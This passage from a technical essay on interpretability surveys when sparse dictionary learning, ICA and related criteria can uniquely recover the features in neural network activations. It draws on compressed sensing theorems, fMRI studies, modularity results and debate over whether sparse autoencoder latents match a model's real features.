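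The width d matters more in practice. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, cite a standard condition from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The condition requires d to be at least a constant times k log(n/k). For n = 131,072 directions and k = 20 active features, k log(n/k) is about 176.

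The spark condition covers every possible vector, including unusual ones. Li, Cichocki and Amari (2004) show in *Analysis of Sparse Representation and Blind Source Separation* that if the directions and strengths are random, a code with fewer than d nonzero coefficients is the unique sparsest one with probability one. For example, four random directions in three dimensions have a spark of 4, which guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. But a vector that combines a₁ and a₂ has a second 2-sparse code only if it also lies in the plane of a₃ and a₄, which has probability zero when the strengths are random.

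### When the dictionary is unique

The proof assumed that the dictionary A was known. In practice it is unknown, and a different dictionary might reconstruct the same data from its own k-sparse codes. Hillar and Sommer proved that if A meets the spark condition and the data are sufficiently varied, any dictionary of n directions that reconstructs the data exactly from k-sparse codes has the same directions and codes as A, up to order and scale.

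When k = 1, one activation vector per source is enough. Each vector lies on the line of its source, so a rival dictionary must have a direction on each of the n lines. The lines are all different because the spark exceeds 2, so each of the rival's n directions lies on a different line.

For larger k, the vectors that share a set of k active sources fill a k-dimensional subspace. There are only finitely many ways to choose k of the rival's directions, so given enough vectors from one subspace, at least k of them must be combinations of the same k directions. Those directions then span the subspace. When k = 2, each pair of sources spans a plane, and the planes of two pairs that share a source meet along that source's direction. A combinatorial lemma, the hardest part of the proof, shows that every such line must contain one of the rival's directions.

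The number of samples depends on C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k sources out of n. Hillar and Sommer give three results:

- A fixed list of k·C(n, k)² codes works for every dictionary that meets the spark condition.
- For a given dictionary, k + 1 random codes from every set of k sources suffice with probability one, which makes (k + 1)·C(n, k) in total.
- If the active sets are also random, (k + 1)·C(n, k)/β samples suffice with probability at least 1 − β.

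For 20 directions with 3 active, these come to about 3.9 million samples, 4,560 samples, and 456,000 samples at β = 1%.

An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein also required (k + 1)·C(n, k) samples, but it assumed that the alternative dictionary met the spark condition too and that its codes were in general position. Hillar and Sommer removed those assumptions, so their result applies to any dictionary an algorithm returns that has n directions and reconstructs the data exactly from k-sparse codes.

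They also describe an experiment in which the codes were easier to interpret than the dictionary. Researchers compressed 16 × 16 patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix and learned a dictionary for the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, they recovered the oriented edges that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Directions in a network's activations can also look meaningless, and people who use SAEs likewise interpret a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it.

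The number of samples required grows far too quickly to be practical for networks. With n = 4,096 directions and k = 20 active, (k + 1)·C(n, k) is about 10⁵⁵, and most combinations of 20 directions would never occur in real text.

Sun and Huang avoid the combinatorial count with a different criterion, which extends their volume method to dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. Among all exact factorizations of the data, they minimize

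½ log det(AAᵀ) + a weighted sum of the sources' l1 norms over the sample.

The first term replaces |det A|, which is defined only for square dictionaries. The minimum provably identifies the dictionary if the codes are scattered widely enough. The codes are identifiable as well if l1 minimization with the true dictionary recovers every code of that sparsity. Most earlier guarantees for l1 criteria were only local.

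If each input activates k random sources with Gaussian strengths, and k is below d, they put the required number of samples on the order of (n²/d) log(n²/d). For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, that is about 340,000. However, their bound on the probability of failure with N samples is

4 exp[(n/2) log(n²/d) − N k²d/n³],

which becomes small at the stated rate only if k grows in proportion to n. With 20 active sources, the bound requires about 7 billion samples, which is still feasible for a language model.

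Their one numerical test used 20 directions in 10 dimensions, with 5 active. From 200 samples, the method recovered the dictionary with a total squared error of about 10⁻⁸ in repeated runs. The combinatorial theorem would require 93,024 samples and their own bound more than 1,180, so both seem to overestimate the number needed in this case. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the minimum in general, because the problem is NP-hard.

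### Noise and the l1 norm

These theorems require exact reconstruction. If every neuron has a little continuous noise, every coordinate is nonzero in every basis, as it is when the sources are continuous and never off. A dictionary with more features than dimensions has the same problem, because reconstructing a noisy vector exactly almost surely takes d directions, and any d independent directions can do it.

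Suppose the true vector is 5a₁ in the plane with three directions, and noise moves it sideways by 0.01. Any two of the three directions can reproduce the noisy vector exactly, so three codes tie for sparsest, with two nonzero coefficients each. Two of these codes have a coefficient near 5 for a₁ and another near zero, while the third uses a₂ and a₃ with coefficients near −5. The l1 norms of the codes are 5.01, 5.02 and 10, so minimizing the l1 norm selects a code close to the true one. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that the l1 solution is robust to noise and the l0 solution is not.

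Another remedy is to allow some reconstruction error and look for a k-sparse code. For this to work, small sets of directions must be far from linearly dependent. Let c be the smallest length of Av over unit vectors v with at most 2k nonzero entries. If two k-sparse codes s and s′ both reconstruct x to within an error ε, then A(s − s′) has length at most 2ε, so the codes differ by at most 2ε/c. The spark condition guarantees only that c is positive. Two unit directions one degree apart are independent, but the point halfway between their tips is within 0.009 of both, so either direction alone can reconstruct it if the allowed error is 0.01. Adding directions to a space of fixed dimension brings them closer together, so the width matters once there is noise.

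Minimizing the l1 norm doesn't always give the sparsest code. If s is the true code, with k active sources, every other code for the same vector has the form s + v, where v is nonzero and Av = 0. Adding v lowers the l1 norm on the active sources by at most the l1 norm of v on those sources, and raises it on the remaining sources by the l1 norm of v on them. So the true code is the unique l1 minimum if every nonzero v with Av = 0 has less than half of its l1 norm on any k entries. This condition is called the null space property. The three directions in the plane satisfy it for k = 1, because v is always a multiple of (1, 1, 1), so each entry has a third of its l1 norm.

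The spark condition does not imply this property. Take the four coordinate axes e₁, …, e₄ in four dimensions and add a fifth unit direction b proportional to (1, 1, −0.1, −0.1). All five are needed for a dependence, so the spark is 5 and every 2-sparse code is unique. But

e₁ + e₂ = 1.42b + 0.1e₃ + 0.1e₄,

and the l1 norm is 2 on the left and 1.62 on the right. Minimizing the l1 norm therefore replaces two real sources with one direction that lies between them and two small corrections.

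A simple test of whether the l1 and l0 solutions agree uses M, the largest absolute value of the cosine of the angle between any two directions. Li and colleagues cite a theorem of Donoho and Elad that they agree if the code has fewer than (1 + M)/(2M) nonzero coefficients. The theorem allows up to five nonzero coefficients when M is 0.1, but only one when M is above 0.5. This limit is conservative. In a simulation with 15 random directions in 10 dimensions, the theorem covered only codes with one active source, but the two solutions agreed more than 97% of the time with five active sources.

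### Whether training produces such activations

The theorems assume that activations have the form As with sparse s. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) ask when training a classifier guarantees activations of this form. In their model, an input is an invertible and possibly very nonlinear function of n sources, and the log-odds between any two labels are linear in the sources. The labels depend on the sources only through r independent linear combinations. A linear readout predicts the label from the network's final hidden layer, which has d neurons.

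If d is at least r, every network with the lowest possible loss has activations of the form As + ν, where the readout ignores ν. Such a network reproduces the true label probabilities, so its log-odds equal the true ones. The network's log-odds are linear in the activations and the true ones are linear in the sources, so the part of the activations that the readout uses must be linear in the sources. ν can be anything, so a researcher would first have to project it away.

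Suppose at most k sources are on at once, and the r combinations that the labels depend on form a matrix with spark above 2k. Zhou and Klindt prove that the network's matrix A has the same spark, so each projected activation vector has a unique k-sparse code. If the matrix also has the null space property, l1 minimization finds that code. The result assumes A is known, and learning A from the activations is the dictionary problem again.

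The theorem allows more sources than neurons only because the labels depend on no more than d combinations of them. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the labels depend on more than d combinations, the best network is generically nonlinear in the sources. But that proof assumes that the sources can take every combination of values in some region, which is impossible if only k of them can be on at once. So neither theorem covers a layer that compresses many sparse features into fewer neurons when every feature matters for the task, as in the toy models of superposition.

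The simulations agree with the theory where it applies. With r = 8, a nonlinear encoder had a lower loss than a linear one when there were fewer than 8 neurons, and both came close to the optimum with 8 or more. A separate test of sparse recovery used 16 sources and 8 neurons. With a known dictionary, an l1 method recovered the sources almost perfectly when one, two or three were active, while the best linear decoder explained only about half of their variance. The encoder in this test was linear by design, so the result does not show whether training leads to a linear encoder.

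Learning the dictionary from the activations alone was less successful. The average correlation with the true sources was about 0.86 with one active source and fell as more became active. With one active source, every activation vector lies on one of 16 lines, so the dictionary is unique given enough data. The shortfall therefore probably comes from the learning algorithm or its settings.

They also proved that with as many neurons as sources, non-negative activations and a limit on total activity lead each neuron to encode one source. Different systems trained on similar data should then share neurons, and the most selective neurons in one system should have the closest counterparts in another. The true sources are unknown in real networks and brains, so they tested this indirect prediction there.

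This held in all twelve ordered pairings of four vision models, and more weakly among the language models GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama. The correlation between selectivity and similarity was not statistically significant in either direction (0.158, p = 0.099, and 0.135, p = 0.31) in recordings of 58 and 110 neurons from the visual cortex of two macaques. These comparisons used individual neurons, not a learned dictionary, so they provide little evidence about sparse recovery.

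### When the width is free

The uniqueness theorems so far have fixed the number of dictionary directions. If that number can vary, minimizing the l0 cost can select the wrong dictionary. Suppose every item has one of five colours and one of three shapes, and its activation vector is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. A dictionary of these eight directions needs two active directions per item, while a dictionary with one direction for each of the 15 combinations, such as "red square", needs only one.

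Both dictionaries give unique codes, so uniqueness can't decide between them. If the eight directions are linearly independent, any code in them is unique. Among the 15 combinations, the smallest dependent sets have four members (for example, red square − red circle − blue square + blue circle = 0). Four exceeds 2k when k = 1, so no activation has two different codes that each use a single combination.

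In the extreme case, a dictionary contains one direction for each data point, so it can represent every point with just one active direction. Li and colleagues exclude this trivial solution by fixing the number of directions in advance.

Fixing the width at eight is not enough to recover colours and shapes here. Seven directions also describe every item: five for the coloured squares, one that turns a square into a circle, and one that turns a square into a triangle. Squares need one active direction and the other shapes need two, so the average is 1.67 active directions per item if the shapes are equally common.

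Both alternatives require the strengths of colour and shape to be fixed. If they vary independently, red squares fill a two-dimensional region, and no single direction can describe them all. One direction per data point would still work for any finite sample.

### Restricting the dictionary

One way to deal with an unknown width is to restrict the allowed dictionaries. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of features as identifiable if every other allowed dictionary for the same data is either nearly the same or a finer version of it. In a finer version, several directions represent one feature, and a positive combination of them approximates the original direction. The identifiable features are then the smallest set that explains the data, and we don't need to know their number beforehand.

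They prove that such a set exists under four main conditions on the data and on every allowed dictionary:

- Each input contains at most a fixed number of features, with non-negative strengths.
- Each feature is reasonably strong on average when it is present.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Any two features rarely occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains another must be far below 1/√n.

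The condition on perpendicular directions rules out the 15 colour-shape combinations, because "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 1/2 if the eight original directions are perpendicular and equally long. But the eight directions probably fail the condition on co-occurrence, since a third of red items are squares and 1/√8 is only 0.35. The theorem concerns large n, so an example with eight features is only suggestive. With 65,536 features, the limit is 1/256, so no feature could share 0.4% of its occurrences with any other. Many pairs of language features, such as "computer code" and "Python", would exceed this limit.

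The limit also appeared in their simulations. With 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of features an SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified training method can find the features. The method sets each latent's bias so that the latent is active on a chosen fraction p of the inputs. If the features have random directions, occur with similar frequency, and are strong enough, at least one latent comes to align with each feature. For this to happen, p must be higher than the feature's frequency but below roughly the square root of that frequency. For a feature present in 0.01% of inputs, p must be between 0.01% and roughly 1%.

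The proof requires roughly n(1/p)ᵏ latents when the k active features are equally strong. For 384 features with 3 active and p = 1%, this is 384 million, whereas about a thousand were enough in simulations. The proof treats each latent as learning independently. In actual training, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction already contains it, so other latents are less likely to learn it too.

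### Charging for the dictionary

Another approach penalizes larger dictionaries. The minimum description length principle selects the model that allows the shortest message from which a receiver could rebuild the data. For an SAE, the message contains the dictionary and, for each input, which latents are active and how strongly. Identifying one latent out of n takes log₂ n bits, so a wider dictionary increases the number of bits needed for each active latent.

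The eight colour and shape directions still do worse than the 15 directions when the description includes the bits needed to identify the active latents. Identifying two active latents among eight takes 2 × 3 = 6 bits, while identifying one among 15 takes 3.9. If the message instead encodes separately whether each latent is on, the most efficient code takes 6.4 bits per item with eight directions and 5.3 with 15.

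A better code would use the fact that each item has exactly one colour and one shape. Choosing one of five and then one of three takes log₂ 5 + log₂ 3 = log₂ 15, or 3.9 bits, the same as choosing one of the 15 combinations. The eight directions then give a shorter total description than the 15 because their dictionary takes fewer bits to store. With 512 dimensions and 8 bits per number, the seven extra directions take 28,672 bits. Under the simpler code, which uses 6 bits per item for the eight directions, the 15 directions would save that many bits after about 13,700 items.

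Researchers who apply the principle to SAEs usually leave out the storage needed for the dictionary, because it is sent only once and the dataset is very large. In this example, that removes the only term that could favour the eight directions. Including this term doesn't guarantee the natural answer either, since the seven directions based on coloured squares take even less storage than the eight.

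When sources are rare and independent, counting the bits needed to record which directions are active works better than counting the active directions. Suppose two independent sources are each on for 10% of inputs, so both are on for 1%. Adding a third direction to replace the other two when both sources are on lowers the average number of active directions from 0.2 to 0.19, but it raises the number of bits from 0.938 to 0.954 when each direction is coded separately. If both sources are on for 5% of inputs instead, adding the third direction lowers the number of bits to 0.859.

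In a small study, researchers used description length to compare SAEs trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The SAEs differed in width and sparsity but had the same reconstruction error. The widest SAEs had the fewest active latents, and their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. Narrow SAEs with many active latents had latents that looked like small fragments or the diffuse patterns that PCA produces. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled longer pen strokes that several digits share.

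The study left out the bits needed to store the dictionary, so the bits needed to specify which latents were active were enough on their own to rule out the whole-digit latents. This is probably because handwriting varies much more than the 15 coloured shapes, so very many whole-digit latents are needed to match the accuracy of shared strokes. The claim that strokes are the better features is based on how the latents look, since MNIST has no known list of true features to compare them with.

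## Independence as a rival to sparsity

Encoding each coordinate separately wastes bits if the coordinates depend on one another, because the value of one gives information about the rest. Minimizing the number of bits therefore favors independent coordinates as well as sparse ones. Some researchers go further and make independence the criterion, treating sparsity as a proxy that works when the independent sources happen to be sparse.

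Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for linear coordinates y₁, …, y_d that are as independent as possible. The usual measure of dependence is the mutual information,

I(y) = H(y₁) + … + H(y_d) − H(y),

where H is the entropy. For coordinates with discrete values, I(y) is the number of bits that separate encoding wastes. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the coordinates are independent.

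### Comon's theorem

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of PCA from uncorrelated to independent coordinates. Its theorem applies when x = As, A is invertible, and the sources s are independent and not constant. If at most one source is Gaussian, the only independent linear coordinates are the sources, up to order and scale. The theorem doesn't require the sources to be zero on any input.

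For two sources with smooth densities, a short proof uses the second derivatives of the logarithm of the density, an approach that *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* applies to the general case. Scale the sources and the new coordinates to have variance 1. Independent coordinates are uncorrelated, so the new ones can differ from the sources only by a rotation or a reflection. Suppose they are turned by an angle θ. The log density of the data is g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂), and differentiating it once with respect to y₁ and once with respect to y₂ gives

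sin θ cos θ · [g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)].

If y₁ and y₂ are independent, the log density is also a function of y₁ plus a function of y₂, so this derivative is zero everywhere. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, g₁″(s₁) must equal g₂″(s₂) for every pair of values. Since s₁ and s₂ vary separately, both second derivatives must be constant. Both log densities are therefore quadratic, so both sources are Gaussian.

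ICA cannot separate two Gaussian sources. If each has variance 1, their joint density is proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The distribution looks the same after any rotation, so every pair of perpendicular axes gives independent coordinates. When several sources are Gaussian, ICA can still recover the non-Gaussian ones.

Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, so many algorithms look for coordinates that are far from Gaussian. One measure is excess kurtosis, the kurtosis minus the Gaussian value of 3. If two independent sources have variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂, the mixture s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ has excess kurtosis

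κ₁ cos⁴ θ + κ₂ sin⁴ θ.

When two sources have equal excess kurtosis (κ₁ = κ₂), mixing them at 45 degrees halves it. Mixing brings coordinates closer to Gaussian, so searching for the least Gaussian coordinates undoes the mixing. This search finds sparse sources easily because they are far from Gaussian. For example, a source that is zero on 90% of inputs and Gaussian on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 27.

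### Where the two criteria disagree

Independence can identify some dense sources that the l0 cost gets wrong. Comon's theorem covers both the independent +1/−1 sources whose sparsest basis consisted of diagonals and the on/off sources that were on 80% of the time. The sparsest basis for the on/off sources contained s₁ and s₁ − s₂, which ICA would reject because the two coordinates are correlated.

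Bénichou and Saito, in *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, give an example with two independent sources whose strengths are uniform between −1 and 1, so the points fill a square. Every basis has an l0 cost of 2, so they compare bases by softer measures of sparsity. Independence selects the true axes, but minimizing the average l1 norm selects axes at 45 degrees to them, where the norm is about 0.94 instead of 1.

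Sparsity has the advantage when sources exclude one another. In the "spike process" that Bénichou and Saito study, each input activates exactly one of n sources, chosen at random, with strength 1. The source basis is the sparsest, with one nonzero coordinate per input, but its coordinates are far from independent, since when one source is active the others are all inactive.

The least dependent basis differs from the source basis. With ten sources, each source coordinate has an entropy of 0.469 bits, for a total of 4.69. The joint entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the mutual information is 1.37 bits. Replacing s₁ with the sum of all ten sources lowers the mutual information to 0.90 bits, because the sum always equals 1 and so has zero entropy. No basis has lower mutual information, because only one coordinate can be constant, and each of the others must split the ten equally likely inputs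 at least as evenly as one against nine, which gives it an entropy of at least 0.469 bits.

This basis gives the wrong directions. Since s₁ is the sum minus the other sources, the direction for each remaining source k becomes aₖ − a₁ instead of aₖ. The basis also need not be sparse. The sources sum to 1, so 1 + sₖ is also a linear coordinate. Replacing sₖ with 1 + sₖ leaves the entropy unchanged but makes the coordinate nonzero on every input.

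Allowing offsets in the l0 cost makes the sparsest bases exactly the least dependent ones, but these bases do not recover the sources. The sum then adds nothing to the count, and the average count falls from 1 to 0.9. Both criteria fail because the strengths are fixed, which makes the sum constant.

Saito (2002), in *The Generalized Spike Process, Sparsity, and Statistical Independence*, draws the strength of the active source from a Gaussian distribution. The source basis is again the sparsest. Because mutual information was too hard to evaluate, he measured independence by an unnormalized version of total kurtosis. The source basis maximizes this measure among perpendicular axes of unit length, but the measure has no maximum among all volume-preserving linear maps. Stretching one coordinate by a factor t and shrinking another by the same factor preserves volume, while the first coordinate's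 contribution grows as t⁴. Normalizing the coordinates would prevent this, so the lack of a maximum is a defect of the substitute measure and only weak evidence against independence as a criterion.

These are deliberately extreme cases. In experiments with synthetic signals and patches of natural scenes, Saito, Larson and Bénichou found that sparsity and independence often selected similar bases. Bell and Sejnowski had used independence on natural images and obtained edge patterns much like those Olshausen and Field obtained with sparsity.

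### The dispute over brain scans

When independence and sparsity lead to similar answers, it is hard to tell which one makes a method work. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that InfoMax and FastICA, the two ICA algorithms most used on functional MRI scans, succeed because they find sparse components. Here, a source is a map of activity over the brain, and the samples are voxels, the small volumes in which the scanner measures blood flow. A map is sparse if few voxels are active.

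The simulations used two maps of 100 × 100 pixels, each with an active rectangle on a weaker background. Sliding one rectangle changed the overlap and hence the dependence between the maps. Rectangles that cover 15% and 20% of the image are independent when they overlap on 3% of it. For one activity distribution, both algorithms failed in this independent case but succeeded when the rectangles did not overlap. With rectangles covering 4% and 5%, both algorithms succeeded at every overlap tested.

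The researchers then scanned three people who watched two flashing wedges, each spanning 120 degrees of a disk. A 40-degree overlap makes the wedges independent within the disk, because 40/120 = 120/360. This overlap gave at best a marginal advantage. Widening the analysis from the voxels that responded to the disk to the whole brain made the maps sparser and less independent, and in most cases improved recovery.

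Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, traced the failures to the shape of the simulated distributions. Each source includes both the active rectangle and the background, so the distribution of its values has two peaks. For the medium and large rectangles, the excess kurtosis was close to zero. The versions of InfoMax and FastICA in the original study rely on heavy tails, so they should perform poorly on such sources whether or not the sources are independent.

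Calhoun and colleagues ran new simulations with independent sources, in which a more flexible ICA algorithm separated all four sizes of rectangle they tried. On an error scale where 0 is perfect and anything below 0.1 is good, it scored 0.009 for the large rectangles, which cover about half the image. FastICA scored 0.31 and the original InfoMax scored 0.92. They also corrected a claim that the algorithms had separated Gaussian sources. Each of those sources switched between two Gaussians of different widths, which gave it heavy tails and an excess kurtosis above 3.

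Calhoun and colleagues' large rectangles are good evidence that ICA does not need sparse sources, because no choice of offset makes a source sparse when half its pixels are active. Their very large rectangle, on which InfoMax and FastICA did best, is less persuasive. They describe it as nearly the least sparse source, but its background pixels are the rare ones, so it becomes sparse once we subtract its typical value. They also point out that sparsity depends on where one puts zero.

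They did not repeat the wedge experiment, so its result still needs an explanation. The extra inactive voxels probably gave the maps heavier tails, which suited both algorithms. If so, the experiment can't show whether the algorithms select for sparsity or just fit the distribution of the sources well.

Independence and sparsity lead to the same criterion for one common choice of distribution. If an ICA algorithm assumes independent sources with Laplace distributions, maximum likelihood minimizes log |det A| plus a multiple of the average l1 norm of the sources. Sun and Huang's method for square dictionaries combines volume and l1 norm in a similar way. Daubechies and colleagues noted the link with l1 penalties and suggested that it may explain why such algorithms are good at finding sparse components.

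Later work on brain scans has not found either criterion to be better in general. *Experimental Comparisons of Sparse Dictionary Learning and Independent Component Analysis* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues) tested both methods on synthetic scans with known sources and found that which one did better depended on how much the brain networks overlapped. *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity* combines independence and sparsity in one algorithm.

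### Range instead of independence

A network may not need fully independent sources to keep them apart. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) study when a network represents each source with its own neurons, rather than how a researcher could find the sources afterwards. They call a representation modular if each neuron depends on at most one source. Zhou and Klindt's result on non-negative activations, mentioned earlier, gives another route to modularity.

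Their model is a linear autoencoder with more neurons than sources. It encodes the sources s as neural activity z and must reconstruct them exactly:

z = W₁s + b₁, s = W₂z + b₂, with every entry of z at least 0.

Of these networks, they study the one that minimizes the average of ‖z‖² plus λ(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²), where ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The first term represents the energy that activity uses, and the second penalizes large weights.

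The offset b₁ determines whether mixing saves energy. Suppose two uncorrelated sources, s₁ and s₂, have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes s₁ alone with weight 1 needs an offset of 1 to stay non-negative, so its energy, measured as average squared activity, is the variance of s₁ plus 1. Two separate neurons, one for each source, use the sum of the two variances plus 2. A mixed neuron, s₁ + s₂ + b₁, uses the sum of the variances plus b₁², which is less if b₁² is less than 2.

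If both sources are sometimes −1 on the same input, b must be 2, and because b² = 4, mixing incurs a larger penalty. If s₁ + s₂ never falls below −1, b can be 1 and the penalty is smaller. The penalty depends on whether the sources can reach their lowest values together, not on how often they do.

The general condition compares every possible mixed neuron with the separate neurons that could replace it. Measure each source from its mean, and choose its sign so that its minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The optimal network is modular if and only if

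(min w·s)² + Σ_{j≠k} wⱼwₖ cov(sⱼ, sₖ) > Σⱼ wⱼ²(min sⱼ)²

for every weight vector w that mixes two or more sources. The minima run over the dataset. The covariance terms appear because positively correlated sources make a neuron that adds them more variable, and so more costly. The weight penalty λ has no effect on the condition.

For two uncorrelated sources that range from −1 to 1, the network is modular if the circle of radius 1 lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains all the data points. Data that fill the whole square meet this condition. Correlations turn the circle into an ellipse, and if they are strong enough, the ellipse becomes an unbounded curve and the network must mix the sources.

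The two lines from the first section fail this test. If only one source is on at a time, with strength 1 or −1, the points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) form a diamond too small to contain the circle. The most energy-efficient network therefore mixes two sources that the sparsest basis would separate.

The optimal network is modular if each source can still reach its minimum when any other source is at its minimum or maximum. Dorrell and colleagues relate this to range independence, the condition that the value of one source does not restrict the range of another. Strongly dependent sources can satisfy it. For example, if two sources take the values +1 and −1 equally often and agree on 99% of inputs, the optimal network is still modular because all four combinations of values occur.

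This last example also shows how much the theorem depends on exact reconstruction, under which a rare input constrains the offset as much as a common one. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some reconstruction error, the network ignored very rare inputs. How often the extreme combinations occur also matters for such a network.

In experiments with linear autoencoders, removing a single data point at a corner turned a modular network into a mixed one. Across many datasets, the condition predicted which networks would be modular, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

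They found the same pattern in networks that the theorem does not cover. In one task, a ReLU network received an image with one bright pixel and output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When region and position were independent, separate neurons encoded them. Removing combinations at the corners of the range caused much more mixing than adding equally strong correlations that left the range intact. An autoencoder for synthetic variables and a model trained on images of three-dimensional scenes behaved similarly.

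In recurrent networks, which carry activity from one time step to the next, they used two oscillations as sources. When one frequency was a whole multiple of the other, some extreme combinations of the two oscillations never occurred, and the neurons mixed them. When the ratio was irrational, the oscillations came arbitrarily close to every combination, and the neurons kept them separate. The neurons also kept them separate at ratios such as 2:3, because enough of the extreme combinations still occurred.

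The range condition may also explain two conflicting findings about grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any point of a hexagonal lattice. In one experiment the cells continued to encode position alone when rewards were present, but in another their firing patterns shifted toward the rewards. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but only the second made some combinations of the two impossible. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in a recurrent network. The network kept position and reward in separate neurons as long as some training rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed them when every room used the same reward locations.

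In one of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded the position of only one. To an observer who knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to a mixture of those two. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic because the researcher's list of variables is incomplete.

The theory doesn't cover superposition, because it assumes more neurons than sources. It also doesn't cover layers like the residual stream, whose coordinates can be negative.

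### Nonlinear mixtures

Comon's theorem also fails when the mixture is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that if x = f(s) for an unknown invertible function f, infinitely many transformations of x give independent coordinates that still mix the sources.

One construction relies on the fact that two independent standard Gaussians remain independent standard Gaussians when rotated. Take two independent sources that are uniform between 0 and 1. Stretch each one separately into a standard Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The results are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both sources. For example, the sources (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.82). Requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, because a nonlinear function can give a source any continuous distribution.

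Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, restore identifiability by restricting f. They keep the assumption of independent sources and add a condition called structural sparsity, which requires that for every source, some set of observed variables has only that source in common. The condition holds, for example, if x₁ depends on s₁ and s₂, x₂ on s₂ and s₃, and x₃ on s₁ and s₃, because x₁ and x₃ share only s₁, x₁ and x₂ share only s₂, and x₂ and x₃ share only s₃. It would fail if every observed variable depended on every source.

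The method looks for a function that reproduces the data with as few dependencies as possible between sources and observed variables. These dependencies are the nonzero entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the observed variables with respect to the sources. A solution that mixes the sources would generally need more dependencies. Under additional conditions on smoothness and on how the derivatives vary, Zheng and colleagues prove that the sparsest function recovers the sources up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each, which can distort a source's scale but can't mix it with another source.

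In the linear case x = As, structural sparsity concerns the zeros of A, whereas the l0 cost counts the nonzero entries of s. All the sources can be active for every input, as long as each affects only some of the observed variables. Zheng and colleagues show that structural sparsity can identify even Gaussian sources in a linear mixture, because rotating the sources leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but usually turns some zeros of A into nonzero entries.

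For neural activations, the observed variables would be the individual neurons, and structural sparsity would mean that each source affects only some of them. This could hold in an MLP layer, but it is hard to justify in the residual stream, where the architecture does not privilege any basis. The main theorem also requires as many observed variables as sources, so it doesn't apply to a layer that stores more features than it has neurons.

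## Doubts that features form a sparse list of directions

Sparsity and independence can select different dictionaries, but using either criterion assumes that one dictionary is right for the whole layer. Several interpretability researchers doubt this. Different parts of a network may compute with different sets of directions, and some variables may be represented by a plane instead of a single direction, or be active on almost every input.

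### Animals and attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, points out that people often conflate three assumptions: that each feature is a single number, that a linear function of the activation vector recovers that number, and that the activation vector is the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The equation x = As expresses the third assumption, which doesn't follow from the other two.

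His counterexample is a language model that represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space. Fifty directions represent attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, and each animal's direction is a different combination of them. One circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular computation, stores facts about elephants and reads the elephant direction. Another reads the furriness direction to predict trouble for people with allergies. The size direction may also represent the size of houses and economies.

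Both the animals and the attributes are features of this model, because circuits read both. But no dictionary can have all 1,050 strengths as coefficients. The animal directions, weighted by their strengths, already sum to the whole activation vector, and so do the attribute directions, so using both gives twice the vector. Halving every coefficient corrects the total, but then half of what the elephant circuit reads seems to come from the fifty attributes, and half of what the size circuit reads seems to come from the animals.

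A sparse method would choose the animals over the attributes, because the code for a text about one animal has an l0 norm of 1 in the animal dictionary and up to about 50 in the attribute dictionary. The animal dictionary makes the elephant circuit easy to describe, but it turns the size circuit into a sum of up to 1,000 small contributions. A dictionary that contains both sets has some appeal, since it can describe a very cute rabbit as a rabbit plus some extra cuteness. But its sparsest code for an ordinary elephant is still the elephant direction alone, so the size latent is zero even though the size circuit reads a large value.

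Some readers objected that the attributes are the real units, since this model represents an elephant only through its attributes and so can't represent a tiny elephant. Bushnaq answered that the model can add the "tiny" direction to the "elephant" direction. Random unit directions in 50 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√50, or 0.14, so each direction only slightly interferes with reading the other. He also argued that describing the elephant circuit by fifty attributes hides the one direction it reads, just as describing it by neurons would.

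In another version of the example, a network draws animals. Its first thirty layers process the request and set fifty attributes, and the next thirty draw whatever the attributes specify. If a researcher set the attributes to a unicorn's values, the network would draw a unicorn even if it had never seen one in training. The drawing layers compute only with attributes, but an SAE trained on their activations would probably return "giraffe" and "elephant", and a wider SAE would probably return "fat giraffe". Bushnaq argues more generally that useful summary variables combine freely, so many of them are active at once.

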